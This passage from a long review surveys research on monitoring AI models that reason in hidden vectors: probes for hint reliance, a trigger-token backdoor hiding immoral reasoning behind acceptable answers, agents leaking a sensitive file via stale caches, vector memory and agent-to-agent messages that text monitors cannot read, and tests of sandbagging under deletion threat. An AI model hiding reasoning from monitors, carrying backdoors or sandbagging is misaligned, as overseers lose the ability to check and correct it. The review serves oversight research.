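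A probe could score highly without detecting the influence of the hint. By the end of their extra training, the models gave the correct hinted answer almost every time, so the questions on which they relied on the hint were nearly the same as those they would have got wrong on their own. A monitor could therefore score well by estimating how hard each question was for the model, which would explain how a reader that saw no reasoning reached 0.87 for the direct-answer model. That estimate might not work when a hint misleads a model on an easy question.

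The probes transferred well to new arithmetic problems, where their scores fell by at most 0.05. On new commonsense questions, CODI's probe dropped from 0.91 to 0.74 and SIM-CoT's from 0.78 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Testing SIM-CoT's probe only on familiar questions would therefore have greatly overstated how much protection it gives on new ones. Flagging every answer that matches the hint scored 0.63 for SIM-CoT on the same commonsense questions, which is better than the probe did.

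### How far the conclusion reaches

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that, in their setup, the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the model reasons in text or in vectors. The arithmetic results fit this well. On commonsense questions, how a model learned to reason also made a considerable difference. The direct-answer model's probe still scored 0.88 on new questions, 0.35 above SIM-CoT's. CODI's probe scored 0.74, close to the 0.76 for written reasoning, so the difference between text and vectors does not fully explain the scores.

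The setup may also understate how much a monitor can learn from written reasoning. The models had learned to write only equations or short facts, so they had little opportunity to mention the user's suggestion. Models that reason in full sentences often mention such hints. In the authority study by Li and colleagues, 73% of the selected reasoning texts referred to the hint. A mention doesn't prove that the hint decided the answer, but it gives a monitor something to investigate.

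All four versions had about a billion parameters and solved short problems. In a larger model that reasons in thousands of vectors, evidence of a decision might be in places that a probe at the answer doesn't cover. The researchers also created the reliance on hints by training on hinted questions, and reliance that arises in ordinary training could look different inside the model.

The experiment gave the models no incentive to hide their reliance. Training a model against a monitor, whether a text monitor or a probe, can produce a model that evades it. Ferreira and colleagues leave open whether the signal in the activations would remain after such training.

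### Probing thoughts behind an acceptable answer

*Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) studies a model whose continuous thoughts are meant to contain harmful reasoning while its answers look fine, a more worrying case than a hint that gives the right answer. The model was GPT-2 Small, trained in stages like Coconut. The data were 12,000 short social scenarios, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning.

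Ramjee added two trigger tokens to the model's vocabulary. The first marked training examples that paired immoral reasoning with a moral action. The second had no effect alone, but the two together marked examples where both the reasoning and the action were immoral. As training replaced the written reasoning with thoughts, the model learned to respond to the triggers as intended.

| Triggers in the input | Reasoning in the training examples | Action in the training examples | Moral actions in testing |
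|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | Moral | 94.2% |
| First only | Immoral | Moral | 91.7% |
| Second only | Moral | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | Immoral | 12.4% |

A text monitor that saw only the actions could hardly distinguish the first two rows. Ramjee trained probes to separate the last two rows, where the actions differ, then tested them on the first two. A probe on the first thought was right 89.4% of the time, and accuracy fell with each later thought, to 58.3% at the sixth. Guessing would give 50%. Ramjee states that accuracy exceeded 88% for every thought, but that fits the pair used for training, not this test.

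Ramjee interprets the decline as a sign that the model plans harm early and then suppresses it, and recommends that monitors focus on the early thoughts. The results could also have a simpler explanation, which is that the probe only detects traces of the first trigger token. That token is the only difference between the inputs in both pairs, so such a probe would transfer from one pair to the other, and the traces could fade over later thoughts. The switch to immoral actions does not prove that the thoughts carried immoral reasoning either, because both triggers stay in the input and the model can use them directly when it answers. A control trigger unrelated to immoral reasoning would help distinguish these explanations.

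The experiment shows that inputs with nearly identical visible results can leave different states in the continuous thoughts, and that a simple probe can find the difference. It remains unknown whether the probe could find harmful reasoning without a planted trigger.

### Probes and written reasoning in ordinary models

Probes can also reveal things that ordinary models leave out of their written reasoning. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied three standard models with four to eight billion parameters. They asked whether a model that gives the hinted answer would have given it without the hint, which is nearly the same question Ferreira and colleagues asked. The hints could point to any option, right or wrong, and took the form of an expert's opinion, a tag in the prompt or an earlier reply attributed to the model.

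Probes applied at the end of the reasoning outperformed GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the full text, though by less for Llama. Probes applied before the model wrote anything did about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the full text. In one example where the text never mentioned the hint, a second set of probes identified the hinted option from Qwen's activations with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Accuracy dropped close to chance in the middle, then rose to 95% near the end.

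This comparison favours the probes in two ways. The researchers removed cases where the reasoning mentioned the expert or the tag, which are the easiest for a text monitor to catch. The probes were also trained on thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-5-nano was given only a description of the task.

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) also trained some text monitors in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* They asked reasoning models for help with harmful tasks and tried to predict from the reasoning whether the model would refuse. The scores below are for a model with seven billion parameters on three sets of requests. They are F1 scores, which combine the share of refusals a monitor finds with the share of its predicted refusals that are right.

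| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained text classifier (ModernBERT) | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| Prompted reader (GPT-4.1-nano) | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

In a smaller test of 60 cases, the probe also beat GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students. The students who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they picked up on irrelevant features such as the length of the reasoning. On two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe still had the highest F1, but text classifiers did slightly or clearly better on a measure that covers all possible thresholds.

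In other cases a trained text monitor can match a probe. In Li and colleagues' study of security flaws, probes could tell whether a model's reasoning identified a flaw, traced the flow of data or assessed how exploitable the flaw was, with AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.98. Text classifiers trained on the same passages did about as well, so the probes may have picked up what the model had just written rather than a separate internal signal. Anyone who recommends probes to make up for missing text should therefore compare them with a text monitor given the same training.

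The difference between tasks that Ferreira and colleagues found also appears in much larger models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. At successive points in the written reasoning, they used a probe to predict the model's final answer and asked a text monitor whether the reasoning had indicated one yet. On questions that mostly require recall, the probe was accurate almost from the start, long before the monitor was. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe assigned more than 90% probability to the model's eventual answer from the first step onward.

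Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference in how quickly the probe and the monitor gained accuracy over the course of the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions but only 0.012 on difficult science questions, where the two improved at nearly the same rate. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so the monitor gained accuracy more slowly than the probe even on the harder questions.

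In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. At each step, they checked whether the logit lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3 and whether the text had stated that answer. The two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement did not differ by a statistically significant amount among the four main models, but for one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, it ranged from 28% on one set of logic puzzles to 91% on another.

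Both studies concern when an answer becomes visible. The answer will be available to a monitor that reads the full text. The timing matters if someone wants to stop a harmful response early, or treats the later reasoning as an account of how the model decided.

### Probes on data they have not seen

Probes on larger models without continuous thoughts can also fail on new inputs, as SIM-CoT's probe did on new questions. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then placed harmful requests in very long prompts filled with code.

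| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple probe, averaging over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Redesigned probe, trained on short prompts | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, then takes a weighted average over the whole prompt. A few harmful sentences may barely change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Training on long prompts largely solved this problem but made training 22 times as expensive. A redesigned probe scores each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest score, so additional harmless text doesn't dilute the signal.

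Kramár and colleagues got their best results by combining probes with text monitoring. The probe classified the clear cases, and the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, went to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide, and it cost far less than running Gemini on everything. Every monitor still missed some disguised requests.

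Experts could label the cyberattack requests by reading them, and the team knew in advance that long prompts would be a problem. Developers who want a probe for harmful continuous thoughts cannot label the thoughts by reading them. They have to infer the labels from behaviour, as Ferreira and colleagues did by removing the hint, or create the behaviour themselves, as Ramjee did. A probe trained either way may miss kinds of harmful reasoning that nobody thought to include in its training data.

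## Agents that store vectors in working memory

The models with continuous thoughts described so far answer one question and stop. An agent also has to act, which it does in text. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (Zou, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) presents HybridAgent, which does part of its reasoning in vectors, writes its tool calls as text and keeps both in a memory that lasts for the whole task.

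### How HybridAgent works

Like Coconut, HybridAgent has a text mode and a latent mode, but it can switch between them many times during a task. It enters latent mode whenever it writes a special marker. Coconut feeds its top-layer vectors back in unchanged, but these differ systematically from the vectors that stand for tokens at the bottom, so a model has trouble handling both in one sequence. HybridAgent first passes the vector through a small network called HybridLink:

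next input = *h* + *W*₂ σ(*W*₁ *h*)

Here *h* is the top-layer vector, *W*₁ and *W*₂ are learned tables of weights, and σ is a simple non-linear function. The first term preserves the information in *h*, and the second moves the result closer to the form of a token's vector. The 14-billion-parameter version solved 88.2% of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500 with this correction and 71.4% without it.

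At each latent step, the program also looks up the token whose vector is closest in direction to the new input. If that token is the closing marker, the agent returns to text mode. A latent stretch lasts between 16 and 256 steps.

Zou and colleagues trained the agent on 54,000 written solutions. They marked routine steps that the model could already predict with confidence as latent, and left tool calls and key decisions in text. Another model then read each solution without the latent steps and put back any steps that a reader would need to follow the agent's decisions. At each latent position, HybridLink learned to produce the vector of the token from the written solution. Unlike Coconut's thoughts, a latent step therefore starts out as an imitation of a word.

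In a final stage, reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, proper formatting and the use of tools. The agent shifted more of its reasoning into latent mode, although the training did not reward either mode directly. HybridLink stayed fixed, and no gradients passed through the latent inputs, so this stage put less pressure on those inputs to drift away from words.

Text, latent steps and tool results all add entries to one key-value cache. The program that runs an ordinary agent can discard the cache between turns and rebuild it from the transcript. HybridAgent's transcript lacks the latent inputs, so its program keeps the cache and extends it at every turn. Zou and colleagues prove that continuing from the stored cache gives the same result as reprocessing the whole sequence, including the latent steps.

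The cache also lets a latent step use earlier latent steps without going through the text written between them. On mathematics problems, the 14-billion-parameter version averaged 183 latent steps. If nobody can read these steps, the longest unreadable path could run through about 183 forward passes instead of one.

### Better results with fewer steps

The table compares the version with eight billion parameters with the best text-only agent trained from the same base model on the same data.

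| Test | HybridAgent | Text-only agent |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (practical questions that need tools) | 43.7% | 38.8% |
| WebWalker (finding information within websites) | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.4% | 8.8% |
| MATH500 | 84.6% | 82.8% |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 43.3% | 41.5% |

The gains in mathematics are smaller than the average margin of error on those tests (about 3.8 percentage points), but the gains on the first three tests are well above the margin for agentic tasks (about 1.7 points). Across model sizes, HybridAgent also used 36–55% fewer tokens and ran 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast, so a developer would have good commercial reasons to adopt such a design even if it made the agent no more accurate.

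### Reading the latent steps as pseudo-text

Zou and colleagues say that anyone with access to the vectors can inspect the latent mode by replacing each vector with its nearest token, which produces what they call pseudo-text. On one geometry problem, the pseudo-text was clean algebra. On a question about the physicist Wilhelm Wien, it had gaps. For example, it said "the key is to the's distance law", where the search results had named Wien's displacement law. A reader could fill that gap from the search results, but not from the pseudo-text alone. The missing word might mean that the vector held a blend of several words, or that the model had not settled on one.

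They scored the pseudo-text from 200 questions for readability and specificity. The readability score is the average similarity between each latent vector and its nearest token, which they compare with the score of random vectors. The specificity score is the pseudo-text's word overlap with its own question divided by its average overlap with other questions from the same test, and anything above 1 counts as specific. As a hypothetical example, pseudo-text that shares 10% of its words with its own question and an average of 2% with the others would score 5.

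These scores show that the vectors lie close to real tokens and that the tokens are on topic. A stretch that only repeated the question would score very well on specificity but reveal nothing about the reasoning. Closeness to a token is also weak evidence of what a vector does, as the continuous prompts that read as unrelated instructions showed. But someone trained those prompts to mislead, while HybridLink learned to imitate the words of real solutions.

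A better test is to change the latent vectors while the agent works and see whether it still solves the problem. The table gives accuracy on MATH500.

| Change to the latent steps | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 88.2% |
| Replace each vector with its nearest token | 82.6% | 87.2% |
| Shuffle the vectors within each stretch | 73.2% | 76.4% |
| Use vectors from a different problem | 44.8% | 48.6% |
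| Use random tokens | 41.2% | 44.6% |
| Prevent latent mode altogether | 80.4% | 78.8% |

HybridAgent depends heavily on its latent steps, unlike the Coconut models that solved logic puzzles just as well without them. But replacing each vector with the nearest plain token lowered its score by only one or two points, which is within the margin of error. This is the best evidence for pseudo-text, because it suggests that the nearest tokens contain almost everything the agent needs to solve these problems.

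The experiment shows that the agent can manage without the rest of each vector, but not that it ignores the rest when it is there. Replacing a vector with a plain token moved it by about a fifth of its length on average. The agent then continued from that token and could work out again whatever it had lost, as a text-only model does. The experiment also covered only mathematics, not the web tasks where the agent gained most. An auditor who wants to know whether pseudo-text would reveal a particular influence, such as a preference for one supplier, would have to plant that influence and look for it.

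### What monitors found without the latent steps

Zou and colleagues also tested monitors that received the text, tool calls and tool results but none of the latent steps. The monitors predicted whether the agent's answer to a mathematics problem was correct. The weak monitor was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-5.6-Luna.

| Measure | HybridAgent, 8 billion | Text-only, 8 billion | HybridAgent, 14 billion | Text-only, 14 billion |
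|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible tokens per problem | 302 | 596 | 284 | 497 |
| AUROC of weak monitor | 0.840 | 0.772 | 0.860 | 0.818 |
| AUROC of strong monitor | 0.961 | 0.935 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| First visible error located correctly | 99.2% | 94.2% | 98.1% | 100.0% |

HybridAgent wrote only about half as much text as an ordinary agent, but the monitors did about as well or better with its text. A weak model could also predict HybridAgent's answer from the visible steps at least as well as it could for the text-only agents. The training data probably explains much of this, since it kept the decisive steps in writing.

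The strong monitor may have needed little of that text, because it can often solve the problem itself and compare answers. Comparing answers doesn't work when an agent gives an acceptable answer for a bad reason, and the experiment did not include such cases. Every search and every line of code HybridAgent runs still appears as text, which is an important advantage over a fully latent system when monitoring for misbehaviour that requires a tool.

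### When the cache and the transcript disagree

Keeping a cache across turns creates a problem even for agents that reason entirely in text. Applications sometimes let an agent explore a step, then reject it and delete it from the transcript. If the program keeps the old cache, the model can still use the deleted material.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested this on seven open models with 3.8 to 36 billion parameters. They gave each model identical visible text with either the old cache or one rebuilt from the cleaned transcript. The agent sent a sensitive file to an unauthorised recipient in 25 of 63 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt one. Two models failed in all nine of their old-cache cases and three in none, and model size did not predict which models failed. An auditor reading the transcript would find the message to the wrong recipient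 but nothing to explain it.

Some serving systems avoid the problem by reusing cached entries only for text in the current request. Other programs can rebuild the cache after a deletion, but HybridAgent's program could do so only if it had saved the latent inputs as well as the text. Its training software already records and replays those inputs, so an operator could add them to the log. An auditor could then reconstruct the cache and read the pseudo-text alongside the transcript.

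### Three sessions with vector memory

A key-value cache normally disappears when a task ends. It becomes long-term memory only if the system stores it and reuses it in later sessions, as the survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) points out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that long-term memory can remove any limit on opaque serial depth if a model reads vectors from memory, processes them further without writing readable text, and stores the resulting vectors.

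An imaginary purchasing agent is as deep as Gemma 3 27B, whose bound for one forward pass is 11,662. In this example, the agent makes one pass between reading its memory and updating it, which keeps the numbers small.

| Session | What the agent reads | What it produces | Longest unreadable path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emails about two suppliers | A vector that reflects one late delivery | 11,662 |
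| 2 | That vector and new emails | A revised vector that counts more strongly against the late supplier | 23,324 |
| 3 | The revised vector and a request to choose a supplier | A written recommendation | 34,986 |

After 1,000 such passes, the path would be about 11.7 million steps long, and nothing in the design would stop it growing. One could calculate a limit from the number of times the agent updates its memory, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that limit to be too high to give any assurance. If the agent instead stored a readable note after each session, every session would start from a readable point and the path would stay at 11,662 steps.

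An auditor of the third session would find the request, the recommendation and any reasons the agent gave. The late delivery might appear in the emails from the first session, but nothing in the text would connect it to the recommendation. If the agent had kept written notes instead, the auditor might read "Supplier A delivered late in March" and could ask whether one delay justified the recommendation.

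Depth grows from session to session only if new vectors are computed from stored ones, and not every vector memory works this way. *KV-LTM* (2026) proposes saving each session's key-value cache together with its raw text. A later session loads the cache to avoid processing the text again, or uses the text instead if the cache is missing or the model has changed. These vectors come from one pass over readable text, so their depth does not grow across sessions.

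The same is true of *Memorilla* (2026), in which an encoder with fixed weights converts each piece of text into vectors once. When the agent needs something from memory, a trained module reads the stored vectors and returns a few new ones suited to the question. In a text adventure game, an agent with this memory completed 37.5% of new games in at least one of three attempts, compared with 25.0% for the same agent given its full history as text. An auditor could keep the original text of every turn but would not know which parts of it the returned vectors contained.

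A long-term version of HybridAgent's cache would have the loop, because its latent steps draw on earlier ones. Zou and colleagues suggest that future agents manage latent working memory directly.

### Notes, activations and updated weights

An agent can also keep what it learns in its weights, the learned parameters that a developer normally fixes before release. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, let a model adjust one table of weights in many of its layers while it processes text. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) explains that in most such systems, the adjustments serve as memory for a single text and the other weights stay fixed. The adjustments carry over to the next session only if the operator saves them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes some methods that are meant to make lasting changes, in which the model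 transfers recent experience into its long-term parameters during periodic "sleep" phases.

Saved updates create the same loop as the purchasing agent's vectors, because each update starts from weights that earlier updates have changed. The table compares what an auditor could learn from the transcript under each form of memory. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes text-based systems including Mem0, a program that processes conversations and saves entries for later sessions.

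| Memory | Example | What an auditor of the transcript would miss | What to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written notes | Mem0 | Details the notes omit, and whether the agent acted on a note | The notes and the conversations behind them |
| Stored activations | KV-LTM | Differences between the cache and the text | The source text and the exact model, to rebuild the cache |
| Updated weights | In-Place Test-Time Training | What the model learned and from which text | Each update, its source text and copies of the weights |

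An auditor can compare an agent's written notes with the original conversation, but if the agent stores information by updating its weights, there may be no separate item to inspect. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trains a model on 20 facts, one after another, then asks it questions without supplying the facts. If the model answers correctly because of that training, the transcript of the question doesn't show where the information came from.

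Earlier safety tests also lose some of their value. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a benchmark report or safety review applies to one specific set of weights. Once the model has learned something in use, those documents no longer describe the model that is running.

Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Update Counts*, propose recording which updates came before each answer. A count of updates can mislead because two systems that each made two updates may have given the same answer at different points, one after the first update and the other after both. The record does not show what an update changed, so the developer also has to test the model's behaviour. One editing method that Zhao and colleagues examined retained new facts at all 13 settings they tried but disturbed unrelated behaviour at every one, which a test of only the new facts would have missed.

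Persistent vectors can also improve safety. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Safin-1* (2026) describes a model with a detachable "Safety State", a set of learned vectors that the model can use at every token. The laboratory trained these vectors on harmful and harmless requests without changing the rest of the model. The vectors reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) by 42% in a model with four billion parameters and by 52% in one with 35 billion. A transcript would not show whether the Safety State was attached. But because it is separate from the weights, a tester can remove it and measure what changes, which is harder to do with behavior learned by changing the weights.

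### Vectors passed between agents

Agents that work together can exchange key-value caches instead of written messages. In a system called LatentMAS, the receiving agent adds the sender's entire cache to its own and continues from there, so nobody else can read what the sender passed on.

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested whether the receiver uses the content of such messages. They made up four names, gave each a code word and showed the list only to the sender. The receiver then had to say which name went with a given code word. With the sender's cache, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered every question correctly. With a cache from a similar list that didn't contain the answer, it was right 23–25% of the time, which is about chance. When the researchers swapped caches between questions, about 64% of its answers matched the wrong cache.

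Swapping in a cache from another question barely changed accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver could solve the problem alone. On school arithmetic, the same model scored 93.7% with either cache. On medical questions, the swap lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, but filling the cache with zeros lowered it by 14.7 points, so the receiver needed a normal-looking cache but not the one from that question. A developer who tested only zeros could easily conclude, wrongly, that the agents were exchanging useful information.

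Other designs pass on less of the private information. With KVComm, which sends the cache entries from 11 of 36 layers, accuracy on the code-word task was 32% with the right cache and about 23% with a mismatched one. The researchers detected no transfer of the private information in C2C, which translates a cache for a different model.

Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that text monitors would miss most when the sender has information that the receiver lacks, though the study did not test monitors. In that case, the vectors can determine the answer, and the written exchange may contain no evidence of where it came from. *KVMARK* (2026) proposes a watermark that reveals whether someone altered a cache on its way between agents, but this would not make the message readable. Some designers would instead attach a short written statement to each vector message. An overseer would still have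 to check that the statement included everything important, for example by giving the receiver only the statement and comparing its answers with those it gives when it receives the vectors.

### Latent visual tokens that hardly affect answers

Some models that answer questions about images also reason in vectors, which are meant to work like mental pictures. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined three such models. The vectors, called latent visual tokens, were very similar across different images and questions, and grew more alike as the reasoning went on.

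The researchers then replaced every latent visual token in a model called Monet with the same fixed vector. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on one benchmark and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points on two others. They also gave Monet its latent tokens without the image and asked it 30 questions about the part of the image that the tokens were supposed to represent. Monet did worse than a model that guessed from the wording of the questions. With the image, Monet answered 77% correctly.

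For comparison, they trained a model to describe the same visual steps in words. When another model rewrote those descriptions to support a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 85.9% to 22.5% on one benchmark and from 74.1% to 24.0% on another. This comparison exaggerates the difference between text and vectors, because the rewritten text pointed towards a wrong answer while the fixed vector only removed information. The similarity of the latent tokens and their failure on the 30 questions are separate evidence that they contained little information.

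A text monitor that cannot read Monet's latent tokens probably misses very little of what determines its answers. In HybridAgent, by contrast, replacing the latent steps with ones from another problem cut accuracy almost in half. Opaque serial depth counts both systems' latent steps as unreadable computation, so an overseer has to replace or swap the vectors to find out which system is using them.

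## DiffusionGemma: text passed on together with vectors

HybridAgent switches between writing text and reasoning in vectors. DiffusionGemma, an experimental text diffusion model from Google DeepMind, passes on both text and vectors each time it revises a draft.

Google DeepMind built DiffusionGemma for speed. An ordinary model loads its parameters from memory for every token it writes, and when it serves a single user, this takes far longer than the arithmetic. DiffusionGemma produces about 20 tokens in each forward pass. According to *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), it writes about 1,500 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip. Gemma 4 26B, the standard model that Google DeepMind retrained to make DiffusionGemma, writes about 300, even with a technique that drafts several tokens ahead. The retraining reduced accuracy somewhat. DiffusionGemma scored 69.1% on the AIME 2026 mathematics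 competition, compared with 88.3% for Gemma 4, and 73.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 82.3%.

### How a block of text takes shape

The model processes the prompt once and stores its key-value cache. The program then fills a "canvas" of 256 positions with random tokens. In each step, one forward pass over the whole canvas gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Attention runs in both directions within the canvas, so a later token can influence an earlier one.

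The program next draws a candidate token for each position. It keeps the candidates the model is most certain about, up to a limit on their combined uncertainty, and puts new random tokens in the other positions. It chooses again at every step, so a token kept in one step can be replaced in the next.

If the program passed on only these tokens, the model would lose its half-formed guesses at the unsettled positions, where the canvas now holds noise. It therefore also passes on a matrix *S*, with one vector for each position:

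*S* = softmax(*ℓ* / *τ*) × *W*

Here *ℓ* holds the scores that the output layer gives to every token at every position, and *W* is the table of the model's token vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The temperature *τ* falls from 0.8 towards 0.4 over the steps, which shifts more probability to the highest-scoring tokens. Each row of *S* is an average of token vectors, weighted by probability. If the model gives "river" 70% and "stream" 30% at some position, that row of *S* is 0.7 times the vector for "river" plus 0.3 times the vector for "stream". At the start of the next step, a small network transforms *S*, and the model adds the result to the vectors of the tokens on the canvas.

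The process ends when the model is almost certain of the whole canvas and its top choices have stopped changing, or after 48 steps. It usually takes about 12 steps. The program then adds the finished text to the context and starts a new canvas with *S* set back to zero. The vectors therefore carry information only within a block, and any information passed to a later block has to be in the finished text.

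Within a block, results from the top layer return to the bottom layer at every step. The opaque serial depth therefore depends on whether the information passed between steps counts as readable. Engels and colleagues calculated it under both assumptions, using the program that Brown-Cohen and colleagues released for bounding a model's depth.

| Model | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) | Relative to Gemma 4 26B |
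|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, readable handover | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, unreadable handover, 48 steps | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last two rows differ by 47 steps, and each step adds 12,435 to the depth. At the usual 12 to 16 steps, the depth with an unreadable handover would be between 160,000 and 210,000. That is roughly 8 to 10 times the depth of Gemma 4, and still far more than that of any standard open model. Anyone can read the tokens in the handover, so which figure applies depends on whether the vectors can be read too.

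### Restricting the vectors to a few tokens

Engels and colleagues had reason to expect DiffusionGemma's vectors to be readable, because its formula allows only averages of token vectors, whereas Coconut feeds back whatever its top layer produces. But the small weights in an average over 262,000 tokens can carry a great deal of information, and a model could in principle learn to use them as a private code.

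To test whether DiffusionGemma needs the small weights, the researchers kept the leading tokens at their original probabilities at every position and step, and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose the model gives "river" 70%, "stream" 20% and "creek" 5%, and divides the last 5% unevenly among all other tokens. A rule that keeps tokens above 3% preserves those three words. Each of the other 262,141 tokens then gets about 0.00002%, whatever the model had assigned to it.

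Engels and colleagues tested the restricted model on programming tasks, competition mathematics and science questions. It did as well as the unrestricted model when they kept the eight most likely tokens at each position, or only those with a probability above 3%. Tighter limits tended to lower the scores. They caution that the lower scores may exaggerate how much the model needs the discarded tokens, because the even spread is an unfamiliar input that could hurt performance by itself.

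The test shows that DiffusionGemma can do these tasks with only a short list of words at each position. But it still passes on a blend of those words, and the restriction leaves their probabilities exact. A reader who sees "river 70%, stream 20%, creek 5%" knows which words went into the vector, but not whether the model uses the difference between 70% and 71%. The scores are also averages over tests of ability, none of which involved misbehaviour, and Engels and colleagues leave open whether the restricted model fails on particular problems.

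The restriction could also be a safeguard. An operator could leave it on permanently, with no loss on the benchmarks tried so far, and save the lists with the transcript. The vectors could then carry only the listed words, their weights and the total weight left over. A block of at most 256 tokens would produce 24,576 entries to read, from eight tokens at each of 256 positions over 12 steps. Engels and colleagues did not build a working monitor of this kind, and they expect that such long inputs would make one expensive.

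### What the lists contain

A list of words helps an overseer only if the words make sense in context. Engels and colleagues therefore checked how many of them were guesses at text that the model went on to write. They gave it 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and let it run for all 48 steps. They assigned each listed token to the first of these categories that fitted:

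1. It matches the final token at that position.
2. It matches a final token up to ten positions away.
3. It is similar in meaning to the final token at that position.
4. It is similar in meaning to a final token nearby.
5. None of these applies.

With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of the tokens fell into the first four categories even at the earliest steps. Many of the tokens matched nearby text because the model predicted a word before it predicted the word's exact position. When it wrote a function to check for balanced brackets, for example, the word "bracket" was a likely candidate at a cluster of positions before its final positions were fixed.

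The top-eight rule left many more tokens unexplained, especially in the later steps. By then the model is often almost certain of one token, but the rule still keeps eight, so the other seven have hardly any probability. Engels and colleagues suspect that these tokens are noise but cannot rule out that they carry hidden reasoning. The 3% threshold discards such tokens without hurting performance, so the model does not need them for the benchmark tasks.

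The categories define a match loosely. A listed token counts as similar if its vector is among the 50 closest to that of the final token, and with 21 positions to compare, it can qualify by matching any of about a thousand tokens. That is only 0.4% of the vocabulary, so a random token would rarely qualify. But commas and words such as "the" occur close to almost any position, and comparing the list with the final text of an unrelated answer would show how many matches are due to them. The tokens that match nothing, up to 15% of the list at the start, deserve the most attention from a monitor. Some may be alternative wordings that the model dropped, but they would also include any reasoning that never reaches the final text.

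### Monitoring compared with Gemma 4

Engels and colleagues also tested monitors on DiffusionGemma's finished reasoning and answer, without the lists. They used the public part of the tests from OpenAI's *Monitoring monitorability*, which fall into three groups. In the first, the testers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to infer whether the change affected the model's reasoning. In the second, the model gets a problem that it can solve only with certain known theorems, and the monitor has to find one of them in the text. In the third, the task's outcome reveals misconduct, for example when the model is asked about a chart that the testers have removed. Monitors did about equally well with DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4.

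DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning than Gemma 4 in all of these tests. On seven benchmarks in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, it averaged about 4,000 tokens per problem and Gemma 4 about 7,200. The report attributes DiffusionGemma's shorter outputs to the final stage of its training, which nearly halved their length. OpenAI found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so DiffusionGemma might have been easier to monitor than Gemma 4 if both had reasoned at equal length. Engels and colleagues could not check this because developers cannot set how long either model reasons.

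The tests also favoured DiffusionGemma because its answers ran over many blocks. Only text passes from one block to the next, so a monitor could read everything that later blocks had to build on. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence about reasoning that fits into a single block, where the model can rely most on vectors. Engels and colleagues propose new tests with fewer than 256 tokens of reasoning. Such tests would matter more if developers made the canvas larger, since a model could then do more complex reasoning before it had to finalise any text.

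The comparison also covers only half of the 12 public datasets. It omits five because at least one of the models did not respond enough to the change in the prompt, and another because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved. The remaining six concern hints, a user's opinion about a moral dispute, and theorems. The omitted datasets include both tests of deliberate deception, one in which a model threatened with deletion may give wrong answers on purpose and one in which it may pretend to have read a missing chart. DiffusionGemma reassuringly did not lie about the chart, but the experiment therefore cannot show whether a monitor would have noticed such a lie.

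### Following the reasoning from draft to draft

The restriction test suggests that people can read the snapshots, which is evidence of variable transparency. Algorithmic transparency means being able to see how the model got from one snapshot to the next. This is harder to achieve with DiffusionGemma than with an ordinary model, because every position on the canvas can change at every step and any change can influence any other.

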